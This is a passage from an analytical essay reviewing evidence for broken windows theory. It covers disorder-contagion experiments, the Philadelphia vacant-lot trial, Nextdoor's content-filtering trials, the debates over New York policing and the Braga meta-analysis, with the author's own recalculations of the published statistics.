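| Sign of disorder | What people could do | Share who did it without the disorder | Share who did it with the disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in an alley | Drop a flyer | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence | Go through a closed entrance | 27% | 82% |
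| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Drop a flyer | 30% | 58% |
| The sound of illegal firecrackers | Drop a flyer | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a letterbox | Steal €5 | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a letterbox | Steal €5 | 13% | 25% |

In all six experiments, people who saw or heard one rule being broken were more likely to break a different one. Keizer and colleagues proposed that most people want to behave appropriately, but also want to avoid effort and to gain things. They argued that evidence of others behaving inappropriately weakens the first goal, so the desire for comfort or money has more influence. The police in Groningen generally tolerate littering, so Keizer and colleagues thought it unlikely that passers-by had taken litter as a sign that they could get away with theft.

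The theft results matter most for serious crime, but they are the weakest. The percentages correspond to 9 thefts among 71 people at the clean letterbox, 16 among 60 at the one with graffiti and 18 among 72 at the littered one. Keizer and colleagues reported the litter result as statistically significant, with a probability of 0.047 that chance alone would produce so large a difference. But the test statistic they printed, 3.545, corresponds to a probability of about 0.06 on the usual two-sided test, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

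In *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015) repeated two of these experiments in Munich and added one on jaywalking. When they scattered rubbish in the bicycle parking areas of two student dormitories, the share of students who dropped a flyer rose from 35 to 54 percent. They had put out flyers in the clean areas a week earlier, so some students may have littered because they were annoyed to find a second one. At pedestrian lights, 18 percent of people crossed on red when nobody else did, and 45 percent when they saw someone else cross, though the second group had only 29 people.

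For the theft experiment, Keuschnigg and Wolbring dropped envelopes of money in front of two letterboxes and, to create disorder, chained a pair of wrecked bicycles nearby. The bicycles raised the share of passers-by who stole an envelope from 13 to 20 percent. When the envelope's window showed a €5 note, disorder roughly doubled theft, from 10 to 21 percent. With €10 the effect was weaker and not statistically significant, and with €100 it disappeared. They had expected this, reasoning that people use litter as a quick guide to whether anyone will object, which is good enough when little is at stake. Someone tempted by €100, they argued, thinks harder about the risk and pays less attention to the bicycles. They concluded that tidying up may prevent small violations without averting serious crime, but acknowledged that stealing a letter was the most serious offence they could test.

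Lanfear's experiment in Seattle was much larger. Over four summers, he and his colleagues dropped stamped envelopes containing a $5 bill near letterboxes in 13 census tracts and watched 2,786 people walk past. In the disorderly condition, they spread litter on the pavement and put out a yard-sale sign covered in graffiti. The theft rate was 1.6 percent on tidy streets and 1.8 percent on untidy ones. But there were only 47 thefts in all, so his estimate is compatible with anything from a reduction in theft of about 40 percent to an increase of about 85 percent. That range includes sizeable effects, but not quite the doubling found in Groningen.

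The way researchers count people may account for part of the disagreement. Lanfear's figures include everyone who walked by, and 90 percent of them left the letter where it was. Some may not have noticed it. Among the people who picked it up, the share who kept it rose from 14 percent on tidy streets to 22 percent on untidy ones, which looks more like the Dutch result. But theft was no more common on the untidy streets, and the share rose because fewer people there posted the letter, 6 percent of passers-by instead of 10.

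Disorder also made people less helpful in Munich. The share who posted the letter fell from 19 to 12 percent, a drop of a little under two-fifths, the same as in Seattle. This is the most consistent result across the two cities, and it is more relevant to informal control than to theft. If litter makes people less willing to post a lost letter, it may also make them less willing to phone the police when someone is breaking into a car, although neither experiment tested that.

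Volker (2017, *Revisiting Broken Windows*) ran 84 experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods to test whether the Dutch findings held beyond one area. The effect of disorder was smaller than earlier researchers had thought, and it varied with the neighbourhood and the person. Keuschnigg and Wolbring also found variation, but with no single pattern. Litter increased littering significantly only in the dormitory where students were close to one another, while wrecked bicycles increased theft significantly only in the district where community ties were weak. They compared only one dormitory or letterbox of each kind, so it is hard to know whether community ties caused either difference.

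These experiments measure what people do within minutes of seeing a mess. The decline Kelling and Wilson describe takes months or years, as residents withdraw and robbers notice. Litter that an experimenter removes the same afternoon cannot start that process, so even if the findings about passers-by are all correct, they don't show whether neighbourhoods decline in this way.

### Repairing vacant land

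A longer test requires changing a place and leaving it that way. Charles Branas and colleagues did this in Philadelphia for *Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land* (2018). They randomly selected 541 vacant lots and randomly assigned them to different treatments. Contractors cleared some lots of rubbish, levelled the ground, planted grass and trees, and put up a low wooden fence. They only mowed and picked up litter on others, and left the rest alone. The researchers measured the effects using police records and interviews with 445 nearby residents during the 38-month study.

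Residents near the treated lots reported 58 percent fewer worries about their safety when they went outside, and they used outdoor space for socialising 76 percent more. In neighbourhoods below the poverty line, gun violence fell by 29 percent around the treated lots, burglary by 22 percent and overall crime by 13 percent, compared with untreated lots.

Because a lottery decided which lots to repair, this trial is much stronger evidence about serious crime than any comparison of neighbourhoods. The result fits Kelling and Wilson's account, in which people return to a street once it looks cared for, but it also fits other explanations. An overgrown lot is a convenient place to hide a gun or wait for a victim, so clearing it would make shootings less likely even if nobody took the weeds as a sign of neglect. The trial therefore supports repairing vacant land more firmly than it supports any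 theory of why the repair works. A police chief could not infer from it that arresting people who drink on a vacant lot would have the same effect, because arrests would leave the lot overgrown.

Braga and colleagues cite Peter St. Jean's 2007 study of Chicago's hot spots, the small places where robberies, assaults and drug sales concentrate. St. Jean found some support for both broken windows theory and collective efficacy, but neither explained why crime clustered at one spot and not at another nearby. Features of the place that created opportunities for crime were a stronger explanation.

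### Hiding offensive posts

A platform can hide disorder from some people and not others, which a city can't do with graffiti. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network where people join under their real names and talk to others who live nearby. Each trial had 100,000 users, and Nextdoor hid offensive material from half of them.

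In the first trial, run in the United States in 2022, a comment could be hidden if another member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that the moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had already read the comment by the time someone reported it, so the filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12 percent. In the second trial, which began in November 2023 in four English-speaking countries, Nextdoor hid posts and comments from newsfeeds without waiting for reports if they scored 0.70 or more on Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. That cut views of offensive posts by 95 percent.

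The trials test whether offensive behaviour spreads when nobody is punished. Users in the treatment group lost no posts and received no warnings, and the platform did not tell authors that it had hidden anything. If people write offensive comments partly because they see others doing so, those who saw fewer should have written fewer. Grüning and Katsaros found no significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts and comments they wrote. The one exception was that the average comment people read in the second trial became very slightly less toxic. The Facebook threshold study also found no significant effect from hiding comments, though it did find one from deleting them.

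Grüning and Katsaros argue that the first trial's weak filter cannot explain the result, because behaviour still did not change when the cut in offensive content grew from 12 to 95 percent. Their own figures make this less convincing. In the second trial, the average user in the control group viewed about 148 posts, of which only 0.085 were offensive. That is about one offensive post for every twelve users, so the filter had very little to remove. Users in the first trial saw more than two offensive comments each, on average, but the filter left most of them visible. Counting posts and comments together, each trial spared the average user about a quarter of one offensive item. This comparison is rough because the trials differed in length and in how they defined "offensive", but it suggests that the second trial was not a much stronger test than the first.

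Offensive writing was also rare. The average user in the second trial wrote 0.002 offensive comments. Grüning and Katsaros calculated the smallest effect they could reliably detect, which for behaviour this rare is a change of roughly half. The trials measured visits and reading very precisely, so they are good evidence that hiding borderline posts does not drive users away, but they are weaker evidence that offensive behaviour does not spread.

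Nextdoor is also a poor place to look for contagion. People who post under their own names to neighbours they may meet at the shops have reasons to be polite that anonymous users lack. Most of the material was borderline, and neither trial measured threats, stalking or anything that happened offline. Nextdoor randomised individuals, not neighbourhoods. A user in the treatment group did not see an insult, but her neighbours in the control group did, and their replies could still make a discussion she later joined more hostile. Kelling and Wilson's argument is about whole communities, so testing it would require a trial that filtered every user's feed in some neighbourhoods and nobody's in others.

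Laboratory work on trolling, meaning insults, swearing and deliberately disruptive comments, suggests the opposite. Justin Cheng, who also worked on the Facebook study, and colleagues recruited 667 people online for *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017). They gave participants either easy or difficult puzzles, to put them in a better or worse mood, and then asked them to join a discussion of a news article. The first comments in the discussion were either neutral or written by trolls.

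About 35 percent of people who did the easy puzzles and read neutral comments wrote something that independent raters judged to be trolling. The share was about half among people who either did the hard puzzles or read the troll comments, and 68 percent among those who did both. Cheng and colleagues assigned the comments at random, so the results show that reading troll comments caused more trolling. On their own, the troll comments raised the share by about 15 percentage points, less than half of the 36 points that graffiti added to littering in Groningen.

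Differences between the laboratory and Nextdoor probably explain much of the gap in results. Cheng's participants were strangers who had all agreed to comment, and they read several hostile comments immediately before writing. A Nextdoor user might see an offensive post and write about something unrelated days later. The experiments on city streets also observed people moments after they saw disorder. Together, the laboratory and Nextdoor findings suggest that rudeness spreads within a conversation and fades afterwards, though none of these studies tested how long it lasts. Platforms therefore have a reason to act on the first hostile replies in a thread, before other people join in, but less reason to expect that a cleaner feed will make people politer in general.

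### How far disorder spreads

The strongest evidence is that one visible minor violation leads to another. Litter leads to more litter, one person crossing on red leads others to cross, graffiti leads to littering, bicycles locked where that is prohibited lead to trespass, and hostile comments lead to more hostile comments. The evidence is weaker for small thefts, which rose with disorder in Groningen and in one district of Munich but not in Seattle. The Munich effect disappeared when the amount that could be stolen reached €100.

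The College of Policing accepts that low-level disorder can lead to other disorder and crime, but it found no convincing evidence for the full sequence from disorder to serious crime that Kelling and Wilson described. It offers two likely reasons. Serious offenders seem to have other priorities, so a robber choosing a location may care more about escape routes and wealthy victims than about broken windows. Residents also often respond to disorder by complaining and demanding more police, rather than withdrawing as the theory predicts, so a neighbourhood with active residents may correct the problem long before it leads to robbery. *Broken Windows, Informal Social Control, and Crime*, a review of recent research, reports some evidence for both broken windows theory and its main rival, but notes that most studies do not provide strong evidence of causation.

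The Philadelphia trial is the exception, and it dealt with derelict lots. Unlike a dropped flyer, a derelict lot remains all year and gives criminals somewhere to operate. The nearest equivalent on a platform may be an abandoned, unmoderated group where people can organise harassment out of view, rather than a rude comment in a busy thread. That comparison is speculative, since neither the Nextdoor trials nor Cheng's experiment measured whether insults lead to threats.

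## Whether punishing minor offences reduces serious crime

Between 1993 and 2013, New York's rate of misdemeanour arrests rose by 54.8 percent and its rate of violent crime fell by about 72 percent. Many people take these figures as proof that the arrests reduced violent crime. The arrests could have done so by catching or deterring offenders, even if disorder does little to cause robbery, so the effect of punishment needs evidence separate from the evidence on disorder.

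### New York's fall in crime

Crime in New York began to fall before misdemeanour arrests rose, which is the first of five reasons for doubt in *Questioning the Logic of Broken Windows* (2015), an article on a London School of Economics blog. In *Carrots, Sticks and Broken Windows*, Corman and Mocan (2002) found that murders, assaults and car thefts all peaked in 1989 or 1990. Misdemeanour arrests rose sharply only from around 1994, when Bratton became commissioner. His citywide policy cannot explain the decline before then, though his earlier campaign in the subway might explain a little of it.

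Crime also fell outside New York. Corman and Mocan report that violent crime dropped by more than 56 percent in New York during the 1990s, by 28 percent in the country as a whole, and by between 33 and 53 percent in Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, Miami and San Diego. Causes shared by these cities, such as the end of the crack epidemic, probably explain much of New York's fall. New York's police force also grew by about 35 percent over the decade, and the number of New Yorkers in state prison grew by 24 percent.

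In *Do Police Matter?*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, Kelling and Sousa (2001) compared violent crime across New York City's 75 police precincts, which had all changed their policing at the same time. They counted murders, rapes, robberies and serious assaults in each precinct from 1989 to 1998, and used misdemeanour arrests as their measure of broken windows policing. After controlling for the number of boys in public high schools, cocaine-related hospital discharges and unemployment, they estimated that a precinct had one fewer violent crime for about every 28 additional misdemeanour arrests, and that the policy prevented more than 60,000 violent crimes in all.

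The estimate has several weaknesses. Kelling and Sousa had cocaine and unemployment figures only for the five boroughs, so every precinct in Brooklyn had the same value, however badly crack had hit it. They left out felony arrests and the size of the police force. They also visited six precincts, which the police department chose, and saw officers respond to minor offences with anything from a reminder to an arrest. This is evidence against the charge of mindless zero tolerance, but it also means that the number of arrests is a poor measure of the policy.

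Kelling and Sousa's total of 60,000 crimes prevented looks too high, even if they are right that one crime was prevented for every 28 misdemeanour arrests. If arrests changed steadily between the years for which they give averages, the police made about 1.6 million misdemeanour arrests in the decade. Dividing that by 28 gives about 58,000, so Kelling and Sousa seem to have counted every arrest, including those that officers would have made under the old policy. Counting only arrests above the 1993 level gives about 10,000 crimes prevented.

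Harcourt and the policy scholar Jens Ludwig then tested the study in *Broken Windows: New Evidence from New York City and a Five-City Social Experiment* (2006). Kelling and Sousa were unwilling to share their precinct data, so Harcourt and Ludwig rebuilt it and reproduced the key estimate exactly. But they attributed the estimate to reversion to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back towards their normal level whatever anyone does.

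Suppose two precincts each have 1,000 violent crimes in a normal year. The crack epidemic hits Precinct A much harder, and the police make more arrests there because it has become more violent. Then the epidemic ends in both precincts.

| | Violent crimes, 1984 | Violent crimes, 1989 | Violent crimes, 1998 | Average misdemeanour arrests a year, 1989–1998 | Fall in violent crime after 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
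| Precinct A | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Precinct B | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

The arrests in this example have no effect. But a researcher who compares arrests with the fall in crime after 1989 will find that the number of crimes fell by 800 more in the precinct with 2,000 more arrests a year. She will avoid mistaking this for an effect of the arrests only if she compares precincts where violence had risen by the same amount beforehand.

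The real precincts followed a similar pattern. Violence fell most after 1989 in those where it had risen most between 1984 and 1989, and arrests increased most in those that were most violent in 1989. In Harcourt and Ludwig's simplest calculation, violent crime fell by 30 more offences in a precinct with 100 more misdemeanour arrests a year. The difference shrank to 8 among precincts that were equally violent in 1989, and to 3, too small to distinguish from zero, when the calculation also allowed for the earlier rise in violence, police numbers and changes in the population.

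Harcourt and Ludwig also objected to how Kelling and Sousa used arrests. The original study compared each precinct's average number of arrests with the trend in its crime, and so ignored whether arrests were going up or down. In Harcourt and Ludwig's example, one precinct's arrests fall from 150 to 50 over three years while its violent crimes fall from 500 to 300. In another, arrests fall from 75 to 25 and crimes from 500 to 450. The first precinct has more arrests on average and the larger fall in crime, so by this method, arrests would appear to reduce crime. But crime falls in both precincts as the police make fewer arrests, and it falls further where they cut arrests more.

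Harcourt and Ludwig therefore compared the change in arrests with the change in violence. They reported no evidence that more arrests went with less crime, but all six of their published estimates are negative, meaning that violence fell further where arrests rose more. Three of the six are statistically significant. Among precincts that started out equally violent, 100 additional arrests went with about 11 fewer violent crimes. Only the estimate with the most controls is almost exactly zero. Unless the table misprints the signs, the New York data support the policy more than their summary suggests, though their overall verdict of "not proven" is fair.

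### The city as a whole

In a paper revised in 2005, Corman and Mocan used monthly figures for all of New York City from 1974 to 1999. They allowed for felony arrests, the size of the police force, the number of New Yorkers in state prison, unemployment, the minimum wage and the number of teenagers. They also compared each month's crime with arrests in earlier months, since a rise in robberies in June may lead to more arrests in June but cannot lead to more arrests in May. When misdemeanour arrests rose by 10 percent, robberies fell by 2.5 to 3.2 percent and car thefts by 1.6 to 2.1 percent. Their main analysis found no effect on murder, assault or burglary, though the results for these crimes varied with how many earlier months they included.

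Misdemeanour arrests rose by about 70 percent in the 1990s. By these estimates, that would have reduced robbery by roughly 17 to 22 percent. Kelling and Sousa put the actual fall at more than 60 percent between 1990 and 1998. So even in a study that supports the policy, it accounts for only about a third of the fall in robbery and none of the fall in murder. According to Corman and Mocan, increases in arrests for the serious crimes themselves mattered more.

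They also thought the minor arrests worked by signalling that the police were serious about crime in general, rather than by keeping offenders locked up. In a study of New York arrests from 1985 and 1986, only 9.4 percent of misdemeanour arrests led to a jail sentence, and those sentences averaged 27.5 days. That is an average of 2.6 days in jail per arrest, too little to prevent much theft.

With data from only one city, it is hard to rule out coincidence. Harcourt and Ludwig illustrated this with the "Broken Yankees Hypothesis", a joke theory that New Yorkers become friendlier and less violent when their baseball team wins. They compared the city's homicides with the running total of the Yankees' World Series titles and often found a statistically significant link. They also noted that crime fell almost everywhere in the 1990s, even in cities with no new policing strategy. That comparison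 is imperfect because some other cities cracked down too. Harcourt and Ludwig report that Chicago's police arrested more than 42,000 people between 1993 and 1995 under an ordinance against gang loitering.

Later estimates were lower than Kelling and Sousa's. Braga and colleagues report that two 2007 studies, by Messner and colleagues and by Rosenfeld and colleagues, found small effects of misdemeanour arrests on crime in New York, and that Greenberg found none in 2014. Harcourt and Ludwig describe a study by Jeffrey Fagan and Garth Davies that tested whether police stops in 1998 predicted crime in each precinct a year later. Stops for suspected violence preceded a fall in homicide deaths among Hispanic New Yorkers. No kind of stop preceded such a fall among black New Yorkers, who bore much of the burden of the policy.

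Worrall (2002), in *Does "Broken Windows" Law Enforcement Reduce Serious Crime?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about California's counties. Property crime was lower where misdemeanours made up a larger share of arrests, and where prosecutors filed more misdemeanour charges for each serious crime. Worrall recognised that a fall in serious crime could instead be the cause, since it gives police more time for minor offences. His measures add to this problem. If prosecutors file 1,000 misdemeanour charges every year while serious crimes fall from 10,000 to 5,000, the ratio of charges to serious crimes doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, although the prosecutors have changed nothing.

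A sudden change in enforcement, such as the New York police slowdown of 2014–15, offers a better test than a decade-long trend. So does comparing places where police changed their approach with similar places where they did not.

### Fifty-six evaluations

Braga and colleagues searched about 18,100 abstracts for comparisons of that kind and found 56 eligible studies, which contained 59 separate tests of disorder policing. Researchers assigned the policing at random in 12 tests, and in the other 47 they compared the treated places with others they considered similar. Police used community problem-solving in 39 tests and aggressive order maintenance in 20. The review does not include the New York studies described above, so it is largely separate evidence.

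Their measure of effect is the ratio worked out earlier for a single study, which they call the relative incident rate ratio. With *a* and *b* for the treated area's crimes before and after the programme, and *c* and *d* for the comparison area's, it is:

(a × d) ÷ (b × c)

In the earlier example, the four counts were 200, 150, 200 and 180, and the ratio was 1.2. The treated area would have had 180 crimes if it had followed the comparison area, so its 150 crimes were about 17 percent fewer. Subtracting 1 from the ratio gives 20 percent, which is how much more crime there would have been without the programme, measured against the 150 that remained.

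Before averaging the logarithms of these ratios, Braga and colleagues estimated how uncertain each one was. For purely random crimes, the variance of the logarithm is:

1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

In the example the variance is 0.022, so the standard error is 0.15. But crimes tend to cluster, as when one burglar breaks into several houses, so Braga and colleagues increased the variance. Their usual adjustment raises the standard error to 0.18. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is also 0.18, so chance could easily produce an effect of that size. A single programme in one area rarely gives a clear answer, which is the main reason for combining studies.

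Braga and colleagues had enough data to calculate an effect for 54 tests. The pooled logarithm of the effect ratio was 0.233, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.262. Dividing 1 by 1.262 gives 0.792, so crime in the treated areas was about 21 percent lower relative to the comparison areas. The paper reports a 26 percent reduction because it subtracts 1 from the ratio. By that method, a ratio of 3 would mean a 200 percent reduction in crime, which is impossible.

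The table below shows the published estimates after the corrected conversion. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Group of tests | Number of tests | Pooled logarithm | Change in crime relative to comparison areas | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disorder policing | 54 | 0.233 | 21% fall | 11% to 29% fall |
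| Randomised trials | 11 | 0.206 | 19% fall | 7% to 29% fall |
| Other comparisons | 43 | 0.252 | 22% fall | 12% to 32% fall |
| Community problem-solving | 35 | 0.286 | 25% fall | 13% to 35% fall |
| Aggressive order maintenance | 19 | 0.090 | 9% fall | 8% rise to 23% fall |
| Areas next to treated places | 22 | 0.216 | 19% fall | 11% to 27% fall |

The randomised trials gave nearly the same result as the non-randomised studies, which makes it less likely that the result came from researchers choosing flattering comparison areas. Crime also fell next to the treated places, so the programmes do not seem to have pushed offenders into neighbouring areas. Braga and colleagues estimated a fall in crime of about 14 percent when they used only the smallest effect from each study, and about 30 percent when they used only the largest. Nearly half of the tests came from unpublished reports and dissertations,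 and a statistical check found no sign that unfavourable studies were missing.

The average is still a poor guide to what any one programme will do. About 83 percent of the variation between the results reflects real differences between programmes and places, by the measure that Braga and colleagues report. Applying the usual formula for predicting a new result to their figures gives a range from a 47 percent rise in crime to a 57 percent fall. A police chief who adopts "disorder policing" without further detail therefore can't be confident that crime will fall.

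All of this evidence comes from official records, mostly reports and calls to the police. In Palos Verdes, California, calls increased during a team-policing programme, and its evaluator suspected that residents had become more willing to phone officers they now knew. This kind of bias would make problem-solving look less effective than it is. Aggressive enforcement could look more effective than it is if it made people less willing to call, because recorded crime would fall even if the number of victims did not.

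### Arrests compared with problem-solving

Braga and colleagues concluded that problem-solving reduces crime and that aggressive order maintenance does not. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. The interval for aggressive order maintenance runs from −0.077 to 0.258 on the logarithmic scale, so the data are compatible with anything from an 8 percent rise in crime to a 23 percent fall, with a best estimate of a 9 percent fall. "No significant effect" here means that the studies were too imprecise to show whether aggressive order maintenance reduces crime, and it should not be read as a finding that arrests do nothing.

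Nor is it clear that the two approaches differ. One result can be statistically significant and another not, even though the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. Braga and colleagues report a significant difference between the two groups, but a simple test using their own estimates does not support this. They give a Z value for each estimate, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, so the standard errors are:

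0.286 ÷ 3.883 = 0.074 for problem-solving

0.090 ÷ 1.059 = 0.085 for aggressive order maintenance

The gap between the estimates is 0.196, with a standard error of about 0.112 (the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors). The gap is therefore 1.74 standard errors wide. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time (p = 0.08), so it is not statistically significant at the conventional 5 percent level.

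The same problem affects their comparison of randomised trials with other studies. They report a significant difference too, but the two estimates, 0.206 and 0.252, are close, and the simple test gives a p-value of about 0.62.

Problem-solving may also have done better partly because of where it was used. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that about 60 percent of the problem-solving studies dealt with hot spots, compared with about 24 percent of the studies of aggressive order maintenance. Taken together, the two kinds of programme reduced crime more at hot spots than across larger areas. In larger areas, crime fell by about 15 percent with problem-solving and about 9 percent with aggressive order maintenance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At hot spots, the estimated falls were 31 and 16 percent, but only four tests there involved aggressive order maintenance. The interval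 for the 16 percent estimate runs from a 54 percent fall to a 52 percent rise, which is too wide to be useful.

Automated moderators usually apply their rules to every post on a platform at once, which is more like increasing arrests across a city than having officers deal with one troubled corner. If the comparison holds, the better-supported evidence, on policing specific trouble spots, applies to them least. An operator who wanted to copy that approach would concentrate on the few groups or threads where serious abuse happens.

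### Trials on both sides

Individual trials of strict enforcement have produced conflicting results. In a randomised trial in three California towns (Redlands, Colton and Ontario), published in 2012, David Weisburd and colleagues found no significant effect on crime, fear of crime or collective efficacy. A quality-of-life campaign in four areas of Chandler, Arizona, did not significantly reduce serious crime either, although Worrall notes that it reduced physical disorder and offences such as prostitution. In Wales, total recorded crime rose by 6.3 percent during a zero-tolerance initiative.

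Enforcement had better results in Newark, where police saturated a neighbourhood with patrols to break up the disorder around street drug dealing. Piza and O'Hara (2014) compared it with similar places and reported significant reductions in crime. A much larger study by Mejia and colleagues (2022) covered 80 Colombian cities where police increased arrests for minor offences at selected places. Crime fell at those places, and there was some evidence that it also fell nearby.

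The Colombian study is among the 56 that Braga and colleagues reviewed, but they left it out of their estimate of 0.090 for aggressive order maintenance because it did not report the counts they needed. Including it would probably have made aggressive order maintenance look somewhat better, though it is impossible to tell by how much. They excluded three other studies for the same reason. One was a randomised experiment in Bogotá that combined extra patrols with municipal clean-ups, where crime fell at the targeted places but partly moved elsewhere.

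The best trials of problem-solving are more encouraging, like the one that repaired vacant lots in Philadelphia. In a randomised experiment in San Diego, action against property managers cut crime at the apartment complexes by 60 percent. In Oakland, California, police and other agencies used civil law to clean up houses, apartment buildings and businesses with drug problems, and calls to the police about drugs fell significantly compared with the control locations. Neither project depended on arresting large numbers of people for minor offences.

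Official bodies have mostly favoured problem-solving. According to Braga and colleagues, a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2018 that general increases in misdemeanour arrests had not been effective in controlling crime. The committee thought there was rigorous evidence for problem-solving at specific places, but found it hard to separate the effect of tackling disorder from the effect of concentrating on hot spots. Elsewhere, Braga and colleagues describe the committee's view of aggressive order maintenance as "mixed", which is milder and closer to what the trials show. The College of Policing concluded in 2021 that zero tolerance is not an effective strategy.

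These verdicts are less independent than they look. The National Academies committee took much of its evidence from *Can Policing Disorder Reduce Crime?* (2015), an earlier review by the same three researchers, which covered 30 tests and found the same split between the two approaches. The College of Policing relied on a 2019 version of that review, and the 2024 review adds a decade of studies to the older ones. Braga also helped run several of the problem-solving projects it includes, in Jersey City, Lowell and Boston. This overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, but the four sources are not four separate confirmations of them.

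### Why the successful programmes work

Tackling disorder can reduce crime for a different reason than the one Kelling and Wilson gave, which was that residents become less afraid and take back control of the street. Braga and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Weisburd and colleagues, which found that very few evaluations had measured these effects on residents. Those that did gave little evidence that reducing disorder made people less afraid or strengthened informal control. Braga and colleagues think the programmes are more likely to work by removing opportunities for crime at particular places. For example, a landlord who evicts a drug dealer and locks the front door makes robbery harder in that building, whether or not the neighbours feel safer.

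Harcourt and Ludwig used a housing experiment to test whether more orderly surroundings reduce crime. From 1994, the US government's Moving to Opportunity programme held a lottery for housing vouchers among about 4,600 families in poor, disorderly public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Families who won vouchers could move to neighbourhoods with much less disorder, and researchers compared them with the other families about five years later. On balance, moving to a more orderly neighbourhood did not reduce people's criminal behaviour.

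The new neighbourhoods were also richer, so any benefit from order alone should have been easy to see, unless living among wealthier people made some newcomers offend more. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that tidy streets make their residents more law-abiding. Like the earlier analyses of residents, it provides little evidence about robbers who come from elsewhere.

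## What happens when punishment of minor violations stops or becomes certain

If summonses and minor arrests hold down serious crime, serious crime should rise when officers stop using them. Researchers can test this when enforcement changes abruptly, provided the reason for the change was unrelated to crime.

### New York's police slowdown

In early December 2014, a grand jury declined to indict the officer whose chokehold had killed Eric Garner. Large protests followed, and many officers believed that Mayor Bill de Blasio sided with the protesters. They began writing fewer summonses and making fewer misdemeanour arrests. On December 20, a gunman murdered two officers in their patrol car. An email reportedly went round the force that night, urging officers not to make arrests or issue summonses "unless absolutely necessary". From December 22 enforcement fell much further and did not return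 to normal until about January 18.

Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, compared those seven weeks with the same weeks a year earlier, adjusting for how crime had changed over the rest of the year. Officers issued about half as many criminal summonses, and complaints of major crimes, such as burglary, serious assault and grand larceny, fell by about 6 percent. Complaints stayed lower for 7 to 14 weeks after the slowdown, for a total reduction of about 2,100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In New York, major crime complaints fell when cops took a break* (2017). Sullivan and O'Keeffe concluded that aggressive enforcement of minor laws "incites more severe criminal acts", a stronger claim than that of most critics of broken windows policing, who say only that it fails to reduce serious crime.

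Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams (2024), in *Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?*, got nearly the same figure, a 7 percent fall in major crime, from the same public records. As a placebo test, they repeated the calculation for the same weeks in eleven other years, when there was no slowdown. Six of those years also showed statistically significant changes in major crime.

The calculation finds significant changes so easily because it treats the city's 76 precincts as independent evidence. A cold December can keep burglars at home in all of them at once, so the precincts are closer to one observation than to 76. The winter of the slowdown did have the largest fall of the twelve. But if the slowdown had no effect and every winter was equally likely to have the largest fall, this would happen by chance one time in twelve, so it is weak evidence at most.

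Data from other winters also show no link between summonses and crime. Major crime did not change in 2017–18, when officers wrote 29 percent fewer summonses than in the previous winter, or in 2015–16, when summonses rose by 91 percent as enforcement recovered.

The other main objection is that Sullivan and O'Keeffe committed an ecological fallacy by assuming that a pattern in the totals also holds for the parts. Suppose a city has two precincts, each with 1,000 major crimes and the same number of summonses in a normal winter. Officers in precinct A cut summonses by 80 percent, and major crime falls by 40 crimes. Officers in precinct B cut them by 20 percent, and major crime falls by 100. Across the city, summonses are down by half and major crime by 7 percent, so a researcher who sees only the totals may conclude that writing fewer summonses reduces crime, even though crime fell more in the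 precinct that cut summonses less.

The real slowdown was just as uneven, with some New York precincts cutting summonses by about 80 percent and others by only 10 to 20 percent. If the slowdown had reduced crime, crime should have fallen most in the precincts with the deepest cuts. Chalfin and colleagues found almost no correlation between cuts in summonses and changes in crime across precincts, and none across the city's 2,163 census tracts. A correlation appears if one counts crimes per resident, but only because of the precinct that includes Times Square, which has about 20,000 residents and more than 450,000 pedestrians a day.

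This test could miss a modest effect, because a single precinct probably records only a few hundred major crimes in seven weeks, and chance moves that number by several percent from one winter to the next. It would also miss an effect that spread evenly across the city, for example if news of the slowdown made people everywhere less angry. But the details don't suggest that kind of effect. The fall was concentrated in crimes committed inside homes, where officers do not patrol. If the slowdown had freed officers to patrol, street crime should have fallen most. Arrests for major crimes fell by 20 percent, much more than the crimes did, so there is no sign that grateful residents were helping detectives solve more cases.

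Chalfin and colleagues concluded that major crime barely changed in either direction. This is also a problem for supporters of strict enforcement, because officers issued half as many summonses and, in the replication's words, "the sky did not fall". But the slowdown lasted only seven weeks in winter, officers stayed on duty and answered calls, and the decline that Kelling and Wilson feared would take much longer to develop.

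Both sides also rely on complaints, and people complain less when they distrust the police. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2025) found that after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, gunshots rose sharply in 13 large American cities while calls to 911 fell. New York's slowdown happened during protests over a death at police hands, and Sullivan and O'Keeffe acknowledged that they could not fully rule out under-reporting.

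Meta similarly reduced its automated detection in January 2025. A before-and-after comparison of one platform has the same weakness that Chalfin and colleagues found in New York. An operator could run a better test by relaxing enforcement in some randomly chosen communities and leaving it unchanged in others.

### After an officer's death

Police also reduce enforcement after a colleague is killed. *The Impact of Fear on Police Behavior and Public Safety* (Cho, Gonçalves and Weisburst, 2023) studied 135 such killings between 2000 and 2018 in a sample of 1,578 American police departments. It compared each department that lost an officer with others that had not lost one at the time, a comparison group that the New York study lacked.

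Arrests fell by 9.5 percent in the month of the officer's death and by about half as much in the next month, then returned to normal. The percentage fall was similar for serious and minor offences, but most arrests are for minor ones. Over the two months, the average city made 134 fewer arrests, including 70 fewer for low-level "quality of life" offences and 19 fewer for serious violence or property crime. Arrests did not fall after officers died in accidents, which suggests that fear, rather than grief or short staffing, caused the pullback.

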